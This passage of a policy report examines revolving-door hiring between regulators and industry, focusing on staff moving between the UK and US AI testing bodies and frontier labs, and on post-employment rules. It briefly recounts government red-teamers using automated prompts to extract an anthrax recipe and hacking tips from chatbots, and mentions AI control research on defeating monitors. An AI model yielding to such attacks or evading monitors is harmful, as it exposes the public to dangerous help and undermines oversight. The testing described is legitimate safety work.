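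Some of these studies found favours in the final year before a move. Lourie's share analysts skewed their work in that year, and Moody's analysts became less accurate about their future employers. Lucca and colleagues mention a 1986 study that found the same pattern in the votes of US communications commissioners. These results suggest that the period before a departure deserves more attention than the two years after it, which most rules concentrate on. Farkas, for example, kept all his duties at the European Banking Authority for three and a half months while a bank lobby was recruiting him. The SEC lawyers are an exception, as they did not become noticeably softer in their final year.

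Research on regulators who come from industry is sparser, and its findings are mixed. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. At the FCC, a 1979 study by Gormley linked commissioners from the broadcasting industry to decisions that favoured it, but Cohen's 1986 study found that commissioners' backgrounds explained little about how they voted.

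### What restrictions change

US law forbids senior federal officials to contact their former agency on official business for a year after they leave. Officials count as senior if their basic pay reaches a set threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues searched the payroll records of 22 million federal employees for signs that people were avoiding the restriction, and found 35 agencies where suspiciously many earned just under the threshold. They estimate that 31 per cent of staff in those agencies held their pay down to stay below it, by accepting smaller raises or passing up promotion, and gave up about $11,000 on average. At the SEC, which was exempt until 2013, the clustering appeared only after the exemption ended.

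People who have received no offer, and may never get one, thus give up a good deal of salary to keep the option open. The restriction they are avoiding is mild, since it bars them from contacting one agency for one year but lets them take the job. A cooling-off period clearly lowers the value of a job offer, but if it depends on salary, the people it is aimed at can avoid it.

The second half of the study is less convincing. Agencies with this clustering issued fewer rules, and their rules cost companies less to follow. Kalmenovitz and colleagues take this as a sign of capture. But these agencies differ from others in many ways, as the researchers acknowledge, and an agency that requires less paperwork is not necessarily lenient. Their model predicts that abolishing the one-year restriction would increase recruitment by 0.1 per cent and leniency by 1.3 per cent. If that is roughly right,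 the restriction makes regulators slightly less lenient and barely hampers recruitment.

Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, studied the effects of these laws on the commissions that set electricity prices in US states. The states adopted the laws at different times between 1960 and 1996, mostly to clean up government generally, so Law and Long could compare states that had just adopted one with states that had not. If the laws freed commissioners from the power companies' influence, prices should have fallen. Industrial prices grew more slowly for about three years and then returned to their earlier trend, while household and commercial prices did not change. Law and Long suggest that large industrial customers, who are well organised, briefly gained the influence that the power companies had lost, and that prices eventually had to follow costs.

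*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with such laws were less likely to take private jobs afterwards, but they also served shorter terms and had less expertise.

Two other studies found that restrictions improved decisions, or at least made them less convenient for industry. According to Emery and Faccio, Tenekedjieva found that insurance commissioners supervised insurers more strictly in states that limited their later moves. In *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market*, Brancaccio and Kang studied state rules for officials who help cities and towns borrow money. The banks that sell municipal bonds earn more from complicated ones, and the bonds became simpler after states restricted the officials' later jobs. Restrictions achieved more in insurance and bonds than in electricity, perhaps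 because officials in those two fields have a lot of discretion over something the industry cares about, whereas an electricity price has to cover the cost of fuel whoever sets it.

The newest study is about politicians. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) examined laws that make state legislators wait before they become lobbyists, which forty states had by December 2025. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from 6.1 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. They also discouraged people from running for office. The average number of new candidates in a race fell by 0.14 from 0.92, or about 15 per cent. The drop was steepest among independents and moderates, and more candidates stood unopposed. Evidence that the laws deterred better-educated candidates was mixed. Fisman and colleagues mention an Italian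 study in which similar rules raised politicians' level of education.

The 15 per cent drop is far larger than the 0.1 per cent in the federal model, but the two are hard to compare because one is a count of actual candidates and the other is a prediction about civil servants. Findings also differ on how long people stay. Legislators under these laws ran for re-election more often, while utility commissioners left sooner. An agency that adopts a cooling-off period should expect some effect on recruitment, but nobody yet knows how large it will be or whether staff will stay longer.

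The research is more useful on how to design a restriction. Emery and Faccio found no increase in contracts when the former official had left government more than two years earlier, so a two-year limit would cover most of the period when contacts and inside knowledge are valuable. Kempf points out that a broad ban would probably reduce analysts' effort more than a targeted ban on moves to firms they have recently rated. A targeted ban would weaken the reward for favouring one firm but keep much of the incentive to become good at the job, so it seems to fit both her results and the patent results.

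### Inspectorates with few inspected parties

A targeted ban works well in a field with hundreds of possible employers, because a rating analyst barred from one bank can go to another. But where an inspectorate oversees only a handful of companies or states, an inspector will soon have examined all of them, and the same ban will bar the inspector from the whole field.

Favouritism can be harder to detect when an agency oversees only a few companies. Patent examiners were generous to the law firm that hired them and also to others where they might have worked. If an inspectorate oversees five companies, all five may be prospective employers, and a bias towards all of them would look like the agency's normal standard. A study that compares the companies with one another would miss it.

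Researchers would also have too few decisions to study. Suppose an agency approves 63 per cent of cases and its staff favour future employers by 8.5 percentage points, as in the patent office. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 475 decisions on future employers, and as many on others, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The European Ombudsman's 2026 inquiry found about 17 moves to the private sector in its sample from nine EU agencies. To reach 475, each of those people would have had to make about 28 separate, comparable decisions about their future employer. Few officials outside a patent office make so many comparable decisions about one company, and nobody could run this test on the IAEA's conclusion about a single country.

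A later downgrade can expose a bad credit rating, and a lack of citations can expose a weak patent, but a nuclear inspector who overlooks a hidden workshop may never learn that it was there. However, groups usually reach the important conclusions in inspectorates, which is a safeguard the patent office lacks. The effect sizes found for patents and ratings, where much depends on one person's judgment, are therefore probably too high for a well-run inspection team. They may be about right for work that one inspector does alone, such as deciding which samples to take or which anomaly to drop.

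None of these studies measures whether officials favour a government they hope to return to, which is the greater worry at the IAEA and the OPCW. The mechanism could be the same, but ministries keep no public lists of returning officials that researchers could use to test this.

The method that Cornaggia and colleagues used offers a partial solution. They could detect a modest bias because a second agency had judged the same company. An inspectorate could likewise have two teams assess some of the same material separately and keep both reports. Because both teams would assess the same site or product, differences between cases would not obscure the result, and far fewer cases would be enough. If a member of one team later joined the inspected party, researchers could compare that person's judgment with the other team's.

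## Moves between governments' AI testing bodies and frontier labs

Two researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, now have technical jobs at OpenAI. The first head of the equivalent US body went to Anthropic. These are the documented moves from either body to a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models), and there have probably been others. Nobody appears to have alleged that any of the three softened a test result. At least six people with lab experience have joined the two bodies, and the UK institute relies heavily on such recruits. In the United States, the most visible pressure on the testing body's independence has come from the White House.

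### What the two bodies do

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023. Its staff look for ways to make AI models do dangerous things. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) described four of them asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks, also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. The testers report what they find to the company, which tries to fix it.

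The institute has no regulatory power, so companies do not need its approval to release a model. A tester who wanted to favour a company would instead have to test its model less thoroughly or argue against publishing a finding. Outsiders would have difficulty noticing this, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

The US body began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. At about the same time, President Trump ordered a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth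 of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Both bodies test models largely by agreement with the companies. In August 2024 NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. According to XenoSpectrum, the centre later made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which developers supply versions of their models without safety controls. An executive order calls for companies to submit new models for review voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

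The UK institute's access to frontier models proved fragile in 2026. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month the White House wanted the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. That position may explain why Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The administration reversed it in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

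A state with an IAEA safeguards agreement must accept inspections, though it can turn away particular inspectors. But AI testers in Britain and the United States can test a company's systems only while the company, and sometimes its government, wants them to.

No international body inspected frontier labs as of December 2026. The European Commission comes closest, because EU law gives it powers over companies that offer their models in the EU. In September the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on developing superintelligence, in a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. A month later the British government was preparing to call for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

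### People who came from the labs

Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before moving to the UK institute. He left DeepMind in December 2023, joined the institute as a research director in April 2024, and later became its chief scientist. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that market forces constantly press labs to choose speed over caution. He had also been uneasy about doing safety work that might speed up AI progress. Someone who leaves a company for such reasons seems more likely to treat it strictly than to favour it.

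Within days of Irving's arrival, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that Google and other AI companies made in May 2024. A strict recusal rule might have kept him from working on a text that his former employer was about to sign, but it would also have deprived the government of one of the few people who could check the technical details. Irving mentions no conditions on his move in either of his published accounts of the job.

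Irving's second account, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), is unusually frank about the bias that a recruit can bring from industry. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks groupthink is one reason why safety teams in companies pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies. He does not suggest that his bias affected any test, but he noticed it only after he had left, and a tester who still had such a bias could overlook the same risks as the labs.

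Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the UK institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. As adviser, she worked on economic growth, and the AI minister credited her with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. For about a year, she helped lead both the government's testing of AI and its efforts to profit from it, although the companies that the institute tests are also possible investors in Britain. This conflict came from her two government roles, not her earlier job at OpenAI.

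Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit research organisation and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced his appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His three-year gap would have satisfied the two-year wait that the European Food Safety Authority requires of experts from industry, but Irving's gap of about four months would not have.

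Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, ran the US centre for a few days in April 2026. Less senior staff have moved too. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining the UK institute. Katarina Slama went there from OpenAI, according to *Katarina Slama*, her entry in the LLMpeople directory of AI researchers.

The most detailed published conditions apply to Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who has chaired the UK institute and its predecessor since June 2023. Under the agreement described in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register kept by Britain's science department at the time, he sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies whose work fell directly within the institute's scope. The sale price reflected the shares' value when he became chair, so he gained nothing from later growth. He had to stay out of procurement decisions involving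 companies he had a financial interest in, and he could not share confidential information with outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed to recuse himself from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies the institute might test.

The sale was expensive, because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was expected to reach $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the lower value would have grown to at most $22.5 million, depending on how many new shares the company issued in between. Recusal could not have dealt with an interest of that size, because almost everything the institute does could affect Anthropic's value. Researchers who come from labs often own shares in their former employers too, but neither government seems to have published what it requires them to do with those shares.

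### Where people went afterwards

Leaving one of these bodies does not usually mean joining a lab, at least among the people whose next jobs are public.

| Person | Post at the testing body | Next role |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US institute, February 2024 to February 2025 | Head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic |
| Tomek Korbak | Researcher on AI control and safety cases, UK institute | Monitoring AI agents at OpenAI |
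| Ollie Matthews | Member of the control team, UK institute | Alignment team at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK institute, until 2026 | Starting a nonprofit research organisation; remains an adviser to the institute |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK institute, until September 2026 | Vice-chair of the institute; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, UK institute | Senior AI post in the science department |
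| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, UK institute, until August 2026 | Return to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency |

Irving left for family reasons. Leung cited personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Both kept a role at the institute, so if either took a job at a lab, it would raise questions about holding both roles at once as well as about the move itself.

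Kelly did not test models herself, but she was director when the US institute reached its agreement with Anthropic. NIST announced the same framework for OpenAI, so there is no sign there that her future employer got better terms. She left in early February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025). Heads of such bodies often leave when governments change, which is enough to explain her departure. According to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, her current job concerns making AI benefit humanity. Anthropic presumably also values her knowledge of how Washington works.

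Korbak and Matthews are closer to being inspectors. Their moves are public because MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, publishes short biographies of both. *Tomek Korbak* lists jobs at Anthropic, then the UK institute, then OpenAI, and Matthews's biography lists a move from the institute to OpenAI. The biographies give no dates, but the institute started its safety case team only after Irving arrived in April 2024.

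Both men worked on AI control, which means overseeing and containing AI systems that may not behave as intended. According to Irving, no company had such defences when the institute began this research. The researchers therefore simulated some and tried to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. OpenAI hired people with experience in a problem it was trying to solve, which fits the schooling hypothesis. It may also have gained some idea of what government testers look for, although this matters less when a tester has done general research than when they have seen a rival's unreleased model.

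Two testers are therefore known to have moved to a lab, or arguably none if "tester" means only someone who examines particular models before release. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, so two is probably an undercount. Two cases are also far too few for the kind of statistical comparison that revealed favouritism among patent examiners.

Press coverage of AI's revolving door mostly concerns political advisers. Financial News (2026) lists Dean Ball, who helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff who became a director of Anthropic in February. Sunak, who created the UK institute as prime minister, now advises Anthropic, one of the companies it tests. These people can offer a company contacts and political judgment, and they could influence whether governments require tests, but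 they did not carry out tests themselves.

### Whether the institutes could do without lab staff

The main defence of hiring from labs is that few other people understand the models well enough to test them. Governments had little expertise of their own, and the UK's AI Security Institute needed staff quickly. Its *Third progress report* describes recruiting leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taking on 23 new researchers within a few months. Companies also tell the institute little about how they train their most advanced models, according to The New York Times, although the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Someone who has trained such a model at a lab can partly make up for the missing information.

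The strongest version of this defence goes too far, because people without lab experience can evidently attack a finished model very well. Xander Davies, who leads the red team that broke OpenAI's safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job after attending Harvard. Beaumont came from GCHQ, and other staff came from universities. Staff without lab experience may be less able to judge whether a company's account of its own training and internal safeguards is plausible, and the institute would probably have been much slower to develop that ability without people like Irving.

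The institute's pay makes it hard to keep staff. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". A $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's maximum, while US patent examiners who became attorneys could expect only about one and a half to two times their old pay.

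A job offer from a lab is worth a great deal to an AI tester, but it encourages leniency only if labs prefer lenient testers. A tester who turned down a lab to join the government can probably get another offer whatever they write about the lab's models, but one straight from university has more to prove. Labs receive the institute's findings and can see who found the serious flaws, much as law firms that defend clients against the SEC can see which of its lawyers are formidable. Rigour therefore probably helps technical staff get hired more than leniency does.

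There are few frontier labs, though, and a tester who hopes to work for one of them might still favour it, as credit analysts favoured the firms that later hired them. Competition for staff may reduce this risk, since a tester who embarrassed one lab could seem attractive to the others. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The AI job move that caused the most trouble in Britain in 2026 involved Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist who had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Since 2022 he had been founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. DSIT published an information request for the declarations he had filed for a role at the AI Safety Institute, so he may have had a formal role there, but he was not a tester.

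Clifford and his investment firm also held stakes in nearly 500 technology companies, according to *Revealed* by Democracy for Sale, which obtained the list through a freedom of information request. The government did not publish these interests while he was shaping its AI policy.

On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, intended to take a job at Anthropic. They assessed whether he could remain chair, and in August they agreed on safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and information from ARIA could not be used to the company's advantage. The public learned of the job on 2 September. He would be managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, according to Stan (2026) in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*.

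Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked:

- how the government had made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence;
- what assessment it had made before agreeing that Clifford could stay;
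- what would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information, even unintentionally;
- whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah thought that questions remained and asked for more information, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

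The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied on 18 September that officials had followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and had considered both actual and perceived conflicts. Clifford would stay under further conditions until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. He had to keep out of decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly through the wider AI sector. He could not use his position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile, and he had to report any public position the company took that might conflict with his duties at ARIA. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during this period and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the conditions.

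In his letter, McDonald answered the questions about safeguards and information in some detail. He described how officials had assessed the conflict but did not give their reasoning. He did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, but he asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

That unanswered question seems the most important. ARIA funds a lot of research that involves AI, so the same conflict would have kept coming up, and the OECD recommends reassigning duties in such cases. A chair who leaves the room whenever a decision might affect the AI sector cannot lead the agency properly. The conditions for Clifford's last two months may have been workable for a caretaker but would have been awkward for a full second term.

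Officials were willing to let Clifford hold a senior job at a frontier lab and a senior public post at the same time. Their August safeguards lasted less than a week under public attention, although the conflict of interest had not changed. The case is also an example of access, because Clifford had worked closely with a government that his new employer wanted to deal with. It does not show that Anthropic received money or favourable treatment from ARIA, and nobody seems to have accused Clifford of arranging either. ARIA does not test AI models, so the case is not evidence that a lab influenced a test.

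### The US centre and the White House

The US centre lost two directors within about three months in 2026. Burns started on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported instead that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining.

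Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him. Fall resigned in July, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. By November the centre still had no permanent director.

If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost the job because his previous employer was Anthropic. Concern about an official's past job is reasonable, and a general rule against hiring recent lab employees would have excluded him. But the White House appears to have objected specifically to Anthropic, with which it was quarrelling, since his work at OpenAI does not seem to have bothered anyone. Other staff could conclude that being seen as friendly to Anthropic is bad for their careers, which might make them harsher on its models than the evidence warrants.

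In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

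Critics of the change fear that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings out of deference to the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, because an administration that wants American companies to lead the world in AI has a reason to play down flaws in their models, and it would have more control over a testing body it had also made more important. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when members of Congress began asking why.

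British testers also work for a government with its own interests. Two of the institute's directors moved to or from other parts of the state, and its current director, Henry de Zoete, had long advised the government on technology, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. A director who hopes for another government post may not want to publish a result that embarrasses ministers or deters an investor. But as far as is publicly known, Britain has not removed a head of the institute because of a past employer or asked the institute's staff to report to the prime minister's political office.

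### Whether anyone has softened a result

Nobody seems to have publicly alleged that a tester at either body changed or withheld a particular result to help a company. The critics quoted by the Associated Press worried about what might happen to the US centre's findings under its new arrangement.

The UK institute's results are some evidence that it is not lenient towards AI companies in general. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including models from Anthropic and Google, and had broken OpenAI's safeguards. Several of its leaders had worked at these companies. Its testers could still have favoured one company by putting less effort into testing its models. The institute could check for this by comparing how many hours its testers spent on each company's models and how long they took to find the first serious flaw.

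Apart from the prospect of jobs, a lab can put pressure on the institute by withholding its next model after a report it dislikes. That would hurt everyone at the institute, not just the tester who wrote the report. The White House's request to keep new models from British testers seems a likelier explanation for Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 than retaliation for the institute's findings on the first Mythos, which were published six days after Anthropic announced that model.

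Comparing the two governments' results may be the best check available. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both bodies access to their models. If British and American testers each finished their reports before seeing the other's, a repeated difference between their results on one company's models would be worth investigating. The two governments could make this comparison, but outsiders cannot while the US centre publishes nothing and the UK institute keeps much of its work private.

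## Employment rules for AI inspectors

AI inspectors can often join a frontier lab soon after they leave their posts. The term here covers anyone who tests frontier models for a public body, even one without legal powers of inspection. British and EU authorities can make inspectors wait up to two years, but must decide this case by case. US law lets them start the next day and mainly restricts what they may say to the government on the lab's behalf. These rules are older than the testing bodies and were not designed for a field with about five large employers, which pay several times a government salary and show testers their products before release.

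### The law today

| Rules | Whom they bind | For how long | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts | Two years after leaving for senior civil servants, normally one year for others | None stated |
| US post-employment law (18 USC 207) | Federal employees | For life, two years or one year, depending on the matter and the person's rank | Criminal penalties |
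| EU Staff Regulations, Article 16 | Staff of the EU's AI Office | Two years after leaving | Discipline, up to loss of pension rights in certain cases |
| EU AI Act scientific panel | Up to 60 outside experts | Their two-year term, which the Commission can renew | Dismissal from the panel |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 outside experts | Their three-year term | None stated |

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science department, so its employees are civil servants. Under the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, those below the top grades need permission for a new job only if their old work had certain links to it. Two of these links would apply to most testers: official dealings with the new employer in the last two years, and access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors, which is hard to avoid for someone who tests several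 labs' models. The department can approve the job, attach conditions or impose a waiting period, and it can bar the person from parts of the new employer's business.

Until the government closed it on 13 October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on moves by ministers and the most senior officials. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The UK government's *ACOBA's closure* explains that officials' applications now go to the Civil Service Commission, which already regulated recruitment. The commission advises only on the most senior people, and its head, Gisela Stuart, wrote in *Advising on exits* that departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. The commission also has to design a system for auditing how departments handle them, according to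 Civil Service World's *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system*.

An ordinary tester's case therefore goes to the science department, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The department publishes summaries of its decisions on senior civil servants but not on lower grades. The public would normally not learn what conditions, if any, applied to the two researchers who went to OpenAI, unless they held senior grades. The department must, however, tell the new employer about any conditions. The rules state no penalty, so the main thing enforcing them may be a lab's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

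US law restricts former officials' contacts with the government rather than the jobs they can take. If officials worked personally and substantially on a specific matter involving named parties, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* permanently bars them from trying to influence the government about it on someone else's behalf after they leave. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year in government. A tester could therefore join a lab the day after testing its model, but could probably never argue with officials about that test. The tester could still coach colleagues to make the argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), only narrow rules for procurement officials and bank examiners go much further.

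Senior officials also face the one-year ban on contacting their old agency. The pay threshold is 86.5 per cent of level II of the executive pay scale. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), from the US government's personnel office (OPM), lists level II at $228,000, so the threshold is $197,220. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at level IV, or $197,200, which is $20 below the threshold, so the ban doesn't cover staff on ordinary pay. It does cover people whom a private company has lent to an agency under the federal exchange programme, whatever they earn. An agency can ask for a waiver if the ban makes it too hard to fill certain posts with qualified people.

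Breaking section 207 can mean up to a year in prison, or five years if the breach was wilful. The United States therefore has the harshest penalties but one of the narrowest rules. The neighbouring section 208 makes it a crime for current federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. The US centre also works with guest researchers and non-profit organisations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and testers who work for another organisation may fall outside both sections.

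In the EU, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind frontier labs make. The office is part of the European Commission, so Article 16 applies to its staff, as it did to Renckens and Farkas, and the Commission can forbid staff from taking a new job. The Act also created a scientific panel whose members advise the office and can test models for it. The Commission announced the panel's first 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

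The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their term, from working for any company that provides AI systems or models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare anything that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including the circumstances of close family. The regulation sets no cooling-off period, so a researcher could leave a lab just before joining the panel and return when the term ends. It does not expressly forbid owning shares either, although members presumably have to declare them. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers.

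The UN's panel has looser rules but also less influence over companies, since its members summarise existing research and do not test models. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their service. An earlier draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, though it explicitly covered perceived conflicts. The final text does not require anyone to publish the declarations. It also allows members to work for AI companies, as long as no more than two share an affiliation. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that some members come from the private sector.

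In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel's first report named its donors but included no declarations by its members. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea. The panel also has links to governments. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

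### How AI differs from nuclear plants, food and medicine

A model tester who wants to work on frontier models has about five labs to choose from, far fewer than the number of companies open to a food scientist who leaves EFSA. After two years of testing, the tester will probably have examined models from most of those labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described the labs as a single, tightly connected ecosystem, in which rivals invest in one another and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Google, for example, has invested heavily in Anthropic, so a tester who owns Google shares has a stake in both.

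The pay gap is also much larger than the one that patent examiners faced. The US limit of $197,200 is close to the UK institute's maximum of £145,000 (about $195,000). New PhDs who join AI companies frequently get twice the cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. At 2026 rates, that is about $394,000 for new PhDs and $986,000 or more for senior researchers. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan 2025) reported that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. The company figures come from a think tank and the press and are less certain than the federal figures, which are official.

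An August 2026 rule lets US agencies raise pay to as much as level I, or $253,100, for the few positions that count as critical, and higher with special approval, according to ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). The level I salary is still less than two-thirds of what a new PhD can earn at a company, and it would put the tester above the threshold for the one-year contact ban.

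Labs give employees much of their pay in shares, which they earn over several years and lose if they leave early. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing more to gain from raising the company's valuation. A tester who still holds such shares would benefit from a higher valuation. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing at close to $2 trillion, more than double the $900 billion expected in May.

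AI inspectors' knowledge also goes out of date faster than that of inspectors in older fields. A nuclear inspector's knowledge of an enrichment plant can stay useful for decades, because the plant stays where it is. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5.1 about five months after giving the UK institute the first Mythos model. Knowledge of one model's weaknesses is probably valuable for only a few months, although knowledge of how the government tests models should last longer. According to Nolan, Google DeepMind reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while continuing to pay their salaries, which gives a rough idea of how long inside knowledge matters to competitors.

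Testers may also see a model months before the public does. According to NIST, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations while Chris Fall was its director, some of them on unreleased models. Rivals would want to know what such a model can do, and so would investors once the lab's shares trade publicly. The information could leak even before a tester changes jobs. Axios reported that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple code names to get confidential information from job candidates. If labs did the same with testers, a rule that takes effect only when a tester leaves would come too late.

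### Selling shares

Requiring inspectors to sell their shares removes a financial interest they already have. The UK institute's chair had to sell his shares in Anthropic, and EFSA bars people who hold shares in the companies its work affects. US law does not require testers to sell, but under section 208 a tester with a large stake in a lab would have very little work to do.

No study seems to have measured whether selling shares changes how strictly people test. The argument for having inspectors sell is that their shares can be worth a lot and that it is hard to find a test that could not affect their value. A recruit who sells shortly before a listing may give up millions, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell at all. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such equity complicates government hiring. An inspectorate could let recruits wait for the first chance to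 sell and keep them away from that company's models until then.

Selling shares in a lab removes an inspector's stake in its present value, but the lab can still offer a former employee a bigger grant of shares to come back, and the inspector may hope for such a job. An inspector may also have a financial interest in the lab through a spouse's shares or through shares in another company that has invested in it.

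### Recusal from a former employer's models

Recusal is meant to deal with loyalty to a former employer or a grudge against one. None of the rules in the table requires a new recruit to stay away from a former employer's models for a set period, although section 208 may keep a recruit away from them while he or she still owns the company's shares.

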